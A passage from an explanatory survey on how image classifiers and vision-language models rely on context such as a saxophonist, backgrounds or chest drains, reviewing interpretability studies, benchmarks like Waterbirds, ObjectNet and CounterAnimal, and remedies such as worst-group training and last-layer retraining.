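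$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the number of points that component $l$ adds to class $k$ for photograph $x$. The researchers worked out what a component represented by looking at the five training photographs with the highest values and at a synthetic picture made to raise that value, starting from plain grey and allowing only small changes. When the synthetic picture showed mainly a feeder and the classifier still labelled it "hummingbird" with high confidence, the component was a strong candidate for a harmful feature.

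One researcher checked all 1,000 classes this way in about 13 hours, or roughly 45 seconds each. A second person reviewed the results and rejected 15 of the 337 features, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Setting a component's positive contributions to zero switches it off, and a repair can be based on this.

The sum is exact, so switching off a component removes a known number of points. But the name "bird feeder" is an interpretation based on a few images. The web photographs were an independent check because they tested the feeder itself rather than the component.

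This approach is likely to miss context that appears in almost every photograph of a class, even though such context may matter more than context that appears in a minority of them. In the simple case where a player adds a fixed number of points whenever he appears, the variance of his contribution is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the photographs that include him. This is 0.13 for a player in 15% of the photographs and 0.25 for one in half of them, but only 0.02 for one in 98%. If every training photograph had a player, his points would become part of the constant and go unnoticed.

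Concept-based methods also look for recurring patterns in a network's activations. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, collected 500 images that a ResNet50 network assigned to a class and kept the activations that supported that class. They reduced these to four patterns, or concepts, and found small crops of other images that matched each one. To test the explanation, they joined four crops, one per concept, into a single image and gave it to the network.

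The crops for each class came from photographs that the network didn't assign to that class, and it didn't assign the crops themselves to the class either. For 911 of the 1,000 classes, the network still assigned the combined image to the class. One example used crops that the network had labelled "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar". The network labelled the combined image "basketball" with a confidence of 0.96. Combining just two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, gave "basketball" a confidence of 0.87, although the network had labelled each one "volleyball" on its own.

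This is good evidence that context can produce a label without the object. It also shows why testing pieces of context together is useful, since neither the jersey nor the floor would have seemed suspicious alone. However, an image made of four stacked crops is even stranger than a photograph with a hole in it. When all four concepts together produce the label, this shows only that the set is sufficient, and some of the concepts may add little.

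When similar classes share context, they need to be compared with each other. For "Alaskan malamute", the network labelled the four crops "Siberian husky", so Herdt and Otero Baguer looked for concepts that separate the two breeds. The network then predicted "Alaskan malamute" with a confidence of 0.81. If players raised the scores for saxophone and trombone equally, comparing those two classes should likewise leave the players out. The importance scores on Serre Lab's website don't show whether a concept separates similar classes, because a concept can account for a large share of one class's score while raising a rival's just as much.

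### Can sparse autoencoders switch the player off?

One component or unit can still mix several things, such as brass tubes and arms. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given part of an image. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately from this list while keeping few features active, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

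In a network like ResNet50, where the class score is a weighted sum of averaged activations, this splits the score as well:

$$f_k = \sum_i \bar z_i\,(w_k \cdot d_i) + w_k \cdot \bar e + \text{constant}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ across the image, $d_i$ is the activation pattern it represents, and $w_k$ contains the weights for class $k$. $\bar e$ is the average of what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A "player" feature would raise the saxophone score if its pattern matched the weights for "saxophone", and setting the feature to zero would remove that increase.

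Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this kind of switch in vision transformers. They rewrite the activations as features and record the reconstruction error. Then they change one feature, reconstruct the activations, add the error back and compare the network's output before and after the change. Adding the error back keeps the output exactly the same unless someone changes a feature. But it also restores any trace of the player in the error, so switching off the "player" feature could understate the player's effect.

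Researchers report that changing features for birds' markings altered the species that a classifier chose. In a network that labels every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without disturbing the rest. Both findings come from intervening on the networks, but others rest on selected examples. For instance, one feature of CLIP, a network trained on images with text, responded to views of Rio de Janeiro and the Brazilian flag but not to Machu Picchu. This suggests that the feature represents Brazil, but selected images can't show that the network uses it for anything.

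Such examples can easily mislead. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2, the network trained without labels, that also responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Someone who had looked only at pictures of Brazil would have given both features the same name.

Sharma changed both the images and the features in a small study that grew out of a bachelor's project. The classifier distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and the autoencoder turned 768 activations at each of 49 positions into 8,192 possible features. Sharma chose eight of these, for parts such as landing gear and fuselage windows. Some tests blurred the part of the image where a feature was strongest, and others set the feature itself to zero.

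As controls, Sharma also blurred a random patch and suppressed another feature chosen at random. Unlike the method of Stevens and colleagues, Sharma's suppression method did not add the reconstruction error back, so Sharma also passed the activations through the autoencoder without suppressing anything, to measure how much damage the reconstruction did by itself.

The study concluded that the features were only partly interpretable and that the evidence for a class was often spread over several of them. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s, so it might stand for either landing gear or the 737. Other features combined part of the aircraft with its surroundings. Sharma chose the eight features because they were interpretable and tested each only on the 50 patches where it was strongest, so they are probably cleaner than most. The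 images were also cropped to the aircraft, which left little context to study.

Suppressing a feature would show whether it affects the saxophone score. To find out whether the feature represents players, one would still need to add players to photographs and remove them. If suppressing the feature and removing the player lowered the score by similar amounts, the explanation would be fairly convincing. If removing the player lowered the score a lot but suppressing the feature lowered it only a little, that would suggest that other features also carry information about the player.

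### Which contexts do these methods miss?

The two-by-two test requires someone to name the cue, such as the saxophone player, before testing it, and so do methods that start from a list of candidates. For the tench, a fish often photographed in the hands of the person who caught it, the strongest cues that *SpurLens* found in five models were a net, a dock, a fishing rod and, for two of the models, a reed. *SpurLens* could find cues such as an angler, or the arm in dumbbell images, only if its list included them.

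Swapping the background tests everything outside the object, including things nobody thought of, but doesn't show which of them mattered. Methods that start from units or components can suggest new candidates, but only from those people have time to inspect. Singla and Feizi looked at five units per class and found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth than among the first few, so there were probably more among the lower-ranked units they didn't inspect. They also warn that their method may miss cues without a clear location in the image. For the saxophone, warm stage lighting could be such a cue, since it has no single region to cover.

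The weight of context also depends on the network. Both they and Neuhaus and colleagues searched for features in adversarially trained networks. Moayeri (2022) found in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* that adversarial training makes ResNets use the background more. Some contexts may therefore matter less in an ordinary classifier, so both teams also tested standard networks.

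Context that touches the object is harder to separate from it. A saxophonist's fingers cover some of the keys, so removing the fingers means inventing the keys behind them, which adds a core feature while removing context. A rectangle around the instrument also contains hands and, as with the harmonica, perhaps part of a face. GrabCut might cut out the fingers along with the instrument, so the "saxophone on a new background" would still include part of the player.

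Human labellers have trouble with the same cases. One of Singla and Feizi's heatmaps covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Only a second picture, which exaggerated whatever the unit responded to, showed that it was the wires. The workers had such a picture for every unit but seem to have relied mostly on the heatmaps. In explaining their answers, they used "highlighted", the word for the heatmap, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", the word for the second picture, only 29 times. They could easily have mistaken a unit that responded to fingers on saxophone keys for one that responded to the instrument.

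A camera on a tripod would avoid many of these difficulties. Someone could photograph a saxophone on a stand, a musician playing it, the same musician in the same position with empty hands, and the empty stage. None of the four photographs would need editing, and the lighting and background would stay the same. A fifth photograph, in which the musician holds the saxophone at his side, would help with the fingers. It would show the same person and instrument as the photograph of him playing, so any difference in score would have to come from how they are arranged or which parts are visible.

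## What happens when the usual context is missing or appears alone?

A classifier that relies on players can miss a saxophone that has no player, and it can falsely report a saxophone when an image shows only a player. In the worked example, the share of saxophones it found fell from 72% to 9% when few of them had players. It falsely reported a saxophone in only 0.1% of the images without one, because a false report required both a misfiring shape detector and a player. If every one of those images showed a player, the rate would be 0.5%.

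Overall accuracy can hide both failures. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so if accuracy in one class falls from 72% to 9%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.063 percentage points. False reports are even harder to see, because every validation image has one of the 1,000 labels. A photo of a musician with empty hands can be in the set only under another label, such as "stage", and if the classifier answers "saxophone", the mistake counts against the "stage" class. The two failures can also cancel out when someone uses the classifier to count the saxophones in a photo archive. If it misses ten and falsely reports ten, the total is still correct.

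### Animals at new camera sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) starts from an anecdote about a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for two beach scenes with cows included "water" and "beach" and never "cow". The paper then uses camera traps to test how well a classifier works in new surroundings. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild to take pictures when they detect heat or movement. They allow a more careful test because no photographer chooses the scene and the background at each site hardly changes.

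Their collection had 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animals. They trained a network on images from ten sites. Then they tested it on images taken at the same sites on other days, and on images from nine new sites. All the sites were in one region, so the species stayed the same. These are the error rates for single images that contain an animal:

| Input | Known sites | New sites |
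|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping cuts the difference in error rate between known and new sites from 22 points to 11.4. This suggests that much of the difference comes from outside the box around the animal, but cropping also enlarges small and distant animals, which helps at any site. Even with crops, the error rate more than doubles from known sites to new ones. A crop still contains some background, and lighting and camera angle also differ at a new site. At one new site, the network mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon. The mix of species was similar at known and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

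Adding more training images from the same ten sites barely improved accuracy on cropped animals at new sites, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a class needed 10,000 training examples to match, at new sites, the error rate that 500 examples gave at known sites, although the trend lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely.

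Finding the animals was much easier than identifying them. The team trained a separate program to draw boxes around animals and scored it on where it placed them. Its mean average precision fell only from about 77% at known sites to about 71% at new ones, and was about 85% at both when it could use several frames from the same sequence. So the animals at new sites were usually visible enough for a network to find.

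The experiment provides less evidence about false reports, in which the classifier reports an animal in an empty frame. The team also trained a classifier with "empty" as a sixteenth class, and its error rate at new sites was 41.08%, but that total combines false reports with overlooked animals and animals mistaken for one another. Researchers still use the collection to test whether a classifier works in a new region. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs it with photographs from the African savanna.

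### Household objects in odd places

A new camera site changes many things at once, and nobody controls which. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people in 2019 to photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The resulting test set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. There is no accompanying training set, and the licence forbids using the images to adjust a network. On the shared classes, networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

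Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to their controls, which remove the usual links between an object and its background, rotation and viewpoint. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the comparison was unfair because ImageNet photographs often show a single object, while ObjectNet photographs show cluttered rooms. A classifier that correctly names the lamp next to a teapot is marked wrong if the photograph's label is "teapot".

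Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. However, his whole-image results were lower than those published by Barbu and colleagues, possibly because he hadn't averaged the networks' answers over several altered copies of each image. Compared with the published results, cropping raised accuracy by only about 10 to 15 points. Even if cropping added 30 points to the best published result, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

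Cropping images to the labelled object's box improved accuracy, even though a crop removes almost all the surroundings and so can't restore the object's usual context. If the networks had failed only because that context was missing, cropping would have helped little. The other objects in the room must have caused much of the loss in accuracy, either because the networks classified them instead or because they left the labelled object small in the image. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) reports that also removing the background inside the box improved accuracy further in its tests.

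ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so the remaining gap doesn't isolate the effect of missing context either. A network may fail on a chair lying on its side because it has rarely seen one from that angle. Borji also found wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and images he thought even people would find hard. People scored about 95% in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, but they named the objects in a whole scene, so they could use context too.

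### Collapsed lungs without chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that most of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in the collection they examined showed a drain. A classifier did far worse on the cases without a drain than it did overall.

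A drain means that doctors have already found and treated the problem. The patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain, and the classifier performed worst on them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, because the class contains unlabeled subgroups with very different results. A drain could also cause false positives, since a patient may still have one after the lung has expanded again.

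Drains can also make a classifier look biased by sex. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of this to drains, which were not equally common in both groups. The difference was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced the groups by drain (p > 0.1), though a non-significant result doesn't prove that no difference remains. Someone who compared only men and women could have mistaken the effect of drains for an effect of anatomy.

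*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes newer models whose overall accuracy still hides a collapse on particular findings. The main result also held on a pneumothorax collection in which a radiologist had outlined every case, so faulty labels taken from written reports don't explain it. These failures differ by diagnosis, though, and may have nothing to do with context.

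### CLIP and the dispute over CounterAnimal

CLIP still relied on background, although many researchers had hoped that broader training data would solve the problem. It learned from 400 million image–text pairs instead of 1,000 fixed classes. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognised 88.3% of water birds pasted onto water but 70.1% of the same birds on land.

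In 2024, Wang and colleagues published CounterAnimal, a test that uses natural photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as covering 45 kinds of animals that are also ImageNet classes, with photographs from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife. Each animal appears on a common background in one part of the set and on an uncommon background in the other. CLIP models did reasonably well on the common backgrounds and significantly worse on the uncommon ones, and Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP partly relies on the background.

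Later work confirmed the drop but disputed the explanation. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found a drop of more than 5 points for every CLIP model tested. It then applied OCCAM, a method that isolates the animal from its background before the network classifies it. The drop should have shrunk if the background were the only cause, but for two large models it stayed at about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked different regions of the images and attributed the drop mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species.

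CounterAnimal has the same weakness as the camera traps and ObjectNet, because its two parts contain different photographs of different animals. People may photograph an animal from further away or at an odd angle when it is in an unusual place. The background probably matters for some models, since not all of their gaps behaved like those of the two large models, but we can't tell how much from the size of the drop alone.

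### Familiar objects in strange company

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, studied the other objects in a picture, which is closer to the case of the saxophone and its player. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked every object from 80 categories. For each pair of categories, they measured how often the two appear together, compared with chance:

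$$\text{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\ln p(a,b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of images that contain $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both. The result, called normalised pointwise mutual information, is 1 if two things always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never appear together. In the worked example, 1% of images contain a saxophone, 20.6% contain a player and 0.8% contain both, so the value is 0.28. In COCO, a toaster and a microwave are a typical pair, and a toaster and a car are an atypical one.

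For each category, the researchers compared photographs containing some of its most typical partners with photographs containing some of its least typical ones. Every model they report on did better with typical partners. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for Co-DINO, a program that locates objects, to 11 points for OpenCLIP, a copy of CLIP trained on two billion image–text pairs. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models were scored on different measures.

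The comparison uses only 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs, and the two sets could also differ in difficulty. When Gairola and colleagues instead ranked the partners by how often they appeared with each object in another collection, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared.

To control the scenes better, the researchers used an image generator to make 5,523 pictures, each showing one object alone or with up to five others. They also trained DINOv3, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, to recognise the COCO categories. As the number of other objects rose from none to four, its score fell only from 91.3 to 88.6 on typical scenes. On atypical scenes it fell from 92.0 to 48.0, which clutter alone does not explain, because clutter would have hurt both kinds of scene similarly.

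That score, F1, falls with both misses and false reports, so a lower score doesn't show which of them increased. A smaller experiment counted only misses. People listed everything they could recognise in 100 pictures of an object alone and 100 pictures of an object with others it never appears with in COCO. They found 98.3% of the objects in the first set and 97.3% in the second. DINOv3 found 98.0% and 67.0%. The objects were therefore easy for people to recognise in both sets, but DINOv3 missed almost a third of those in the second.

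Placing a pair in its usual arrangement, such as a rider above a horse, had no measurable effect on whether the network recognised an object. But the test had only 86 pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect. A network might still recognise a saxophone less often beside a musician than in his hands.

### More data and larger models

More training data didn't reduce the effect of unusual context in these tests. On the generated scenes, the average gap was 10.8 points for CLIP and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which had about five times as many training pairs. Across three generations of DINO, each trained on more images than the last, the gap rose from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9. Gairola and colleagues kept the size of the networks fixed, but the data sources and training methods also changed, so something other than the amount of data may have widened the gap. Larger collections plausibly didn't help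 because they contain the same common pairings of objects and contexts.

Larger networks did better on the same data. The gap was 16.5 points for the smallest OpenCLIP model and 11.0 for the largest, with most of the improvement coming before the largest size. For DINOv3 it fell from 28.1 to 19.8. On scenes where no two of the objects had appeared together in COCO, the smallest DINOv3 scored 19.0 and the larger one 52.8, which is much better but still poor.

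Larger models also make fewer false reports from context alone. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether CLIP models could separate real images of a class from misleading ones, including examples of 50 spurious features found by Neuhaus and colleagues, the team behind the hummingbird and feeder example. These features misled CLIP less than they misled linear classifiers, and they misled larger CLIP models less than smaller ones. But because CLIP's labels are words rather than numbered classes, it was worse at handling ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and writing in the picture.

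### Multimodal models that answer questions

A multimodal language model can answer the question "Is there a saxophone in this picture?", so it is easy to test for false reports. In *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024), researchers asked models about absent objects and sounds that usually occur with something that was present. Using 200 samples for each of three kinds of pairing, they found that such co-occurrences led models to report things that weren't there.

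A year later, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns in realistic questions about images. Even the best models often relied on these patterns. But the effect varies greatly between classes. In *SpurLens*, the strongest cue for "baby pacifier" was a teething toy, with gaps of 40 to 75.3 points across five models. For "hard disk drive", the gaps ranged from −2.7 to 4.7 points. A teething toy looks somewhat like a pacifier, so the larger gaps may partly reflect confusion between similar objects rather than a learned association between objects that appear together.

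Results from 2026 are mixed. Gairola and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision, the only multimodal language model family they tested, had smaller gaps than the other models on the generated scenes, and these gaps didn't grow as the number of strange partners rose. This is encouraging, but the larger of the two versions tested has about seven billion adjustable weights, and the result may not hold for the leading commercial models.

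The benchmark in *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to answer a question when only the surroundings have changed, but to refuse when the subject of the question has changed so that the image no longer supports an answer. For the saxophone, this would mean answering a question about an instrument on a beach but declining to name the instrument of a musician with empty hands. The models tested struggled to do both. A model that refuses whenever a scene looks odd would avoid many false reports, but it would also refuse to answer the question about the saxophone on the beach.

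Context can also change how a model describes an object it has found. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that multimodal models often confuse an object's colour with that of its background. The researchers edited images and concluded that the models infer colour mainly from the surroundings. They support this conclusion with selected examples, which don't show how often models infer colour this way. A test that checked only whether the object was present would miss these colour errors.

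Finding such errors is harder when a model has no fixed task. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that most methods look for groups of images on which a model performs poorly, and that this requires a defined task with right answers. Unlike a classifier with 1,000 labels, a model that describes holiday photographs usually has no such task.

### Does accuracy on new data simply follow accuracy on old data?

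Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give a reason to worry less. They compared many models on test sets that resembled the training data and on sets that differed from it, and found that the two accuracies were strongly correlated. The correlation held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training, on datasets including ImageNet variants, satellite images and wildlife photographs. If the pattern is general, the best way to make a classifier cope with new kinds of photographs may be to improve its accuracy on familiar ones.

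*ObjectNet* reports much the same pattern, with scores on the new images tracking scores on ImageNet, but accuracy still dropped by 40 to 45 points. Accuracy on new images can rise with ImageNet accuracy and remain far below it. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions where the correlation was weaker, including some artificial distortions of small photographs and a collection of tissue images.

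Even a perfect line can hide a group that never improves. Suppose that 90% of the saxophones in an old test set have players and only 60% do in a new one. Take four invented classifiers that all find 20% of the saxophones without players but differ on the others:

| Found with a player | Found without a player | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 74% | 56% |
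| 90% | 20% | 83% | 62% |
| 100% | 20% | 92% | 68% |

Each 9-point gain on the old set comes with a 6-point gain on the new one, so the four results lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other. On average, progress on the old set carries over to new photographs. But the line doesn't show that the last classifier is no better than the first at recognising a saxophone on a bed.

Gairola and colleagues trained several versions of the same DINOv3 network, altering the training photographs differently for each. Six versions scored between 81.6 and 82.2 on ordinary COCO photographs, but between 66.7 and 94.4 on generated scenes that showed objects with atypical partners. The highest-scoring version was trained with pasted objects, some of them from an image generator, which may have helped it on the generated test scenes. But a version that used only objects cut from real photographs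 still reached 87.1.

This result doesn't refute Miller and colleagues, who studied averages over whole collections. Some of the six versions also came from training that changed which objects appear together, which could well break a pattern that holds for ordinary training. The result does mean that accuracy on familiar photographs does little to predict how a network will handle an unusual combination of objects. The line also doesn't measure false reports when the new collection contains no images of context alone.

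### Why confidence scores may give no warning

A classifier can be confidently wrong about an unusual photograph. This is a problem for the many systems that send an image to a person when the highest probability is low. Beery and colleagues show two misclassified bobcats that a fairly strict threshold would have missed. The network called one a cat with an average confidence of 0.82 over three frames, and the other a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

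Softmax is part of the reason, because its probabilities show only how far one label is ahead of the others. Suppose a classifier has three labels, "saxophone", "trombone" and "plunger". A player adds 6 points to the saxophone score, the instrument adds 2, and the other scores stay at 0. The classifier would then label a musician with empty hands "saxophone" with 99.5% confidence, and a saxophone on a bed with only 79%. A system that set aside every image below 90% would accept the musician and send the real saxophone for checking.

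If the instrument instead added 6 points and the player 2, the same rule would accept a photograph of the saxophone alone and set aside one of the musician alone. Whether a confidence check works therefore depends on what the classifier learned from its training photographs.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this problem in programs that try to recognise images unlike the training data. They distinguish features that belong to the class wherever it appears from features that come from the surroundings. When they strengthened the link between surroundings and label in the training set, the programs became much worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Their theoretical analysis gives the same explanation as the musician example: a classifier that relies on the surroundings will treat an image with the right surroundings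 as familiar. They also found that some detection methods reduced the problem more than others.

A classifier's confidence can be misleading even when it was accurate on the training collection. In the worked example, when the shape detector fires and there is no player, the classifier outputs "not a saxophone" with 69% confidence, and it is right for 69% of such images in the training collection. In the collection where few saxophones have players, its confidence on such images is still 69%, but it is right for only a third of them.

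Programs that compare an image's activations with those of the training images, instead of using the class probabilities, can have trouble too. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that they catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how an image was taken, even when those changes reduce accuracy. A saxophone on a bed may be a similar case. ImageNet has many photographs of bedrooms, so such a program may not flag the picture as unusual, even if saxophones and beds rarely appear together in the training images.

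## Can the dependence on context be reduced, and at what cost?

In the worked example, using players pays off only while most saxophones have one. The table gives each classifier's errors on 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show a saxophone:

| Classifier | Saxophones with players | Saxophones missed | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses players | 80%, as in training | 1,000 − 0.9 × 800 = 280 | 0.005 × 19,800 = 99 | 0.38% |
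| Uses players | 10% | 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 910 | 0.005 × 19,800 = 99 | 1.01% |
| Ignores players | Either | 1,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 100 | 0.005 × 99,000 = 495 | 0.60% |

Ignoring players adds 216 errors on images like the training set and prevents 414 on the other collection. On that other collection, the classifier that uses players makes slightly more errors than the 1,000 that a program would make by never answering "saxophone". The two classifiers make the same number of errors when 56% of saxophones have players. The classifier that uses players is therefore better for sorting concert photographs, but worse for a dealer in second-hand instruments.

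Reducing the dependence on context lowers accuracy on familiar data because the shape detector is imperfect. Alavi (2026) makes the same point about a simplified linear model in *Peel, Don't Whack*: if the object doesn't determine the label by itself, the context carries extra information, and discarding it lowers that accuracy.

### Changing the photographs

A player adds 1.39 to the log-odds of "saxophone" because players appear in 80% of saxophone images and 20% of the others. Adding photographs of saxophones without players can remove this effect. If 800 of 1,000 saxophone images include players, 3,000 new photographs bring the share down to 20%. Adding only 600 brings it down to 50%, and a player then adds 0.92. Discarding 750 of the 800 photographs with players also brings the share down to 20%, but leaves only 250 saxophone images for training.

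Another approach is to add players to the other classes, but this takes far more pictures. Raising the share of those classes' images that include a player from 20% to 80% would require 297,000 new photographs. The new photographs also have to be spread across classes. If they all go into "trombone", a player will still make the classifier favor "saxophone" over "teapot".

A related option is to give the context its own label. Neuhaus and colleagues note that the full ImageNet collection has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which are spurious features of "hummingbird", "flagpole" and "koala" in the 1,000-class version. To measure the effect, they built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from photographs that show the context without the object, 75 for each of 100 spurious features. Their score is the chance that a classifier gives the class a higher probability for a photograph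 of the object than for a photograph of only the context. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The network ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on the 1,000 classes alone and 0.910 when trained on the full collection first. The full collection also has about ten times as many images, so the extra labels may not account for all of the improvement. "Flagpole" remained strongly affected by context even though the full collection includes "flag" as a class.

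Editing existing images can reduce the dependence on context without collecting new ones. Pasting each object onto a random background makes each kind of scene equally common in every class. When Gairola and colleagues trained with pasted objects, recognition improved in unusual contexts and hardly changed on ordinary photographs. But replacing the background may leave the saxophonist's fingers on the keys, so fingers would still appear more often with saxophones than with other classes.

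How much the dependence on context falls also depends on the share of images edited. Suppose a program edits half of all the images, adding or removing players at random so that half of the edited images have one. Players then appear in 65% of saxophone images and 35% of the others, and a player still adds 0.62. Alavi likewise finds in his model that context keeps some weight when unedited images remain in the training set.

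An image generator can make such edits automatically, but when it removes the player it may remove the saxophone as well. If the checking program misses this, the training set gains a picture of an empty stage labelled "saxophone". Alavi works out how many such mistakes training can tolerate. Suppose the object agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the images, and a share $\delta$ of the edits wrongly change the object. The object then agrees with the label in only

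$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$$

of the edited images. If $p$ is 0.9 and another kind of context, which the edits leave alone, agrees with the label 80% of the time, $p_\delta$ has to stay above 0.8. The classifier can therefore tolerate faulty edits up to a share of 12.5%. Beyond that, the remaining context outweighs the object whenever they conflict.

The tolerance for faulty edits can be much smaller. In one of Alavi's simulations, the object and the unedited context both predicted the label perfectly until he added one faulty edit among 1,000 examples. After 873 training steps, accuracy on the worst group was zero. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance. In his theory, the object also regains some weight if there is even one genuine example where the unedited context doesn't predict the label.

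### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which saxophones without players contribute little because they make up only 200 of the 100,000 images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training images into groups by label and context, such as saxophones with players and saxophones without. They then minimised the average loss of the group where it was highest:

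$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ for a group and $\ell$ for the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. The training program also keeps a weight for each group. For each image it processes, it increases the weight of the image's group by an amount that depends on the loss, then rescales the group weights so they add up to one. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses get larger corrections.

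In the worked example, the classifier that uses players gets 0% accuracy on the worst group, while the one that ignores them gets 90%.

Sagawa and colleagues tested their method on Waterbirds, a collection they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy on the combinations that are rare in training.

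With the usual settings, ordinary training produced a network that classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighted by how common each group was in training, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Worst-group training raised that figure only to 76.9% with these settings, and it brought no improvement on a collection of celebrity faces. A network that has memorised every training image has almost no loss in any group, so there is no high-loss group for the training to prioritise.

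The method worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly. A strong penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered it to 21.3%, because the rare images were the first that the network failed to fit. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant they chose by testing, raised worst-group accuracy further, to 90.5%. A group with a hundredth as many images gets ten times the addition, to offset the greater risk of memorising it. This adjustment also lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

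The celebrity faces are a useful check because nobody constructed the correlation between hair colour and gender. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. After a wider search for good settings, worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.8% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%.

### Retraining only the last layer

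Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on the background has failed to learn the bird. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. Then they tested each network on the usual backgrounds and on plain grey:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
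|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network given no mismatched backgrounds in this training recognised birds well once the background was removed. It had learned what birds look like but gave the background too much weight. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which has 59 bird classes, so some of their ability to recognise birds probably came from there.

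Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks without this head start, on images like Shah and colleagues' digits stacked on cars and trucks. They could still read the vehicle accurately from the network's activations when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not reliably when it always matched. A few exceptions in the training set may therefore be enough for a network to learn the object, even if it keeps using the context.

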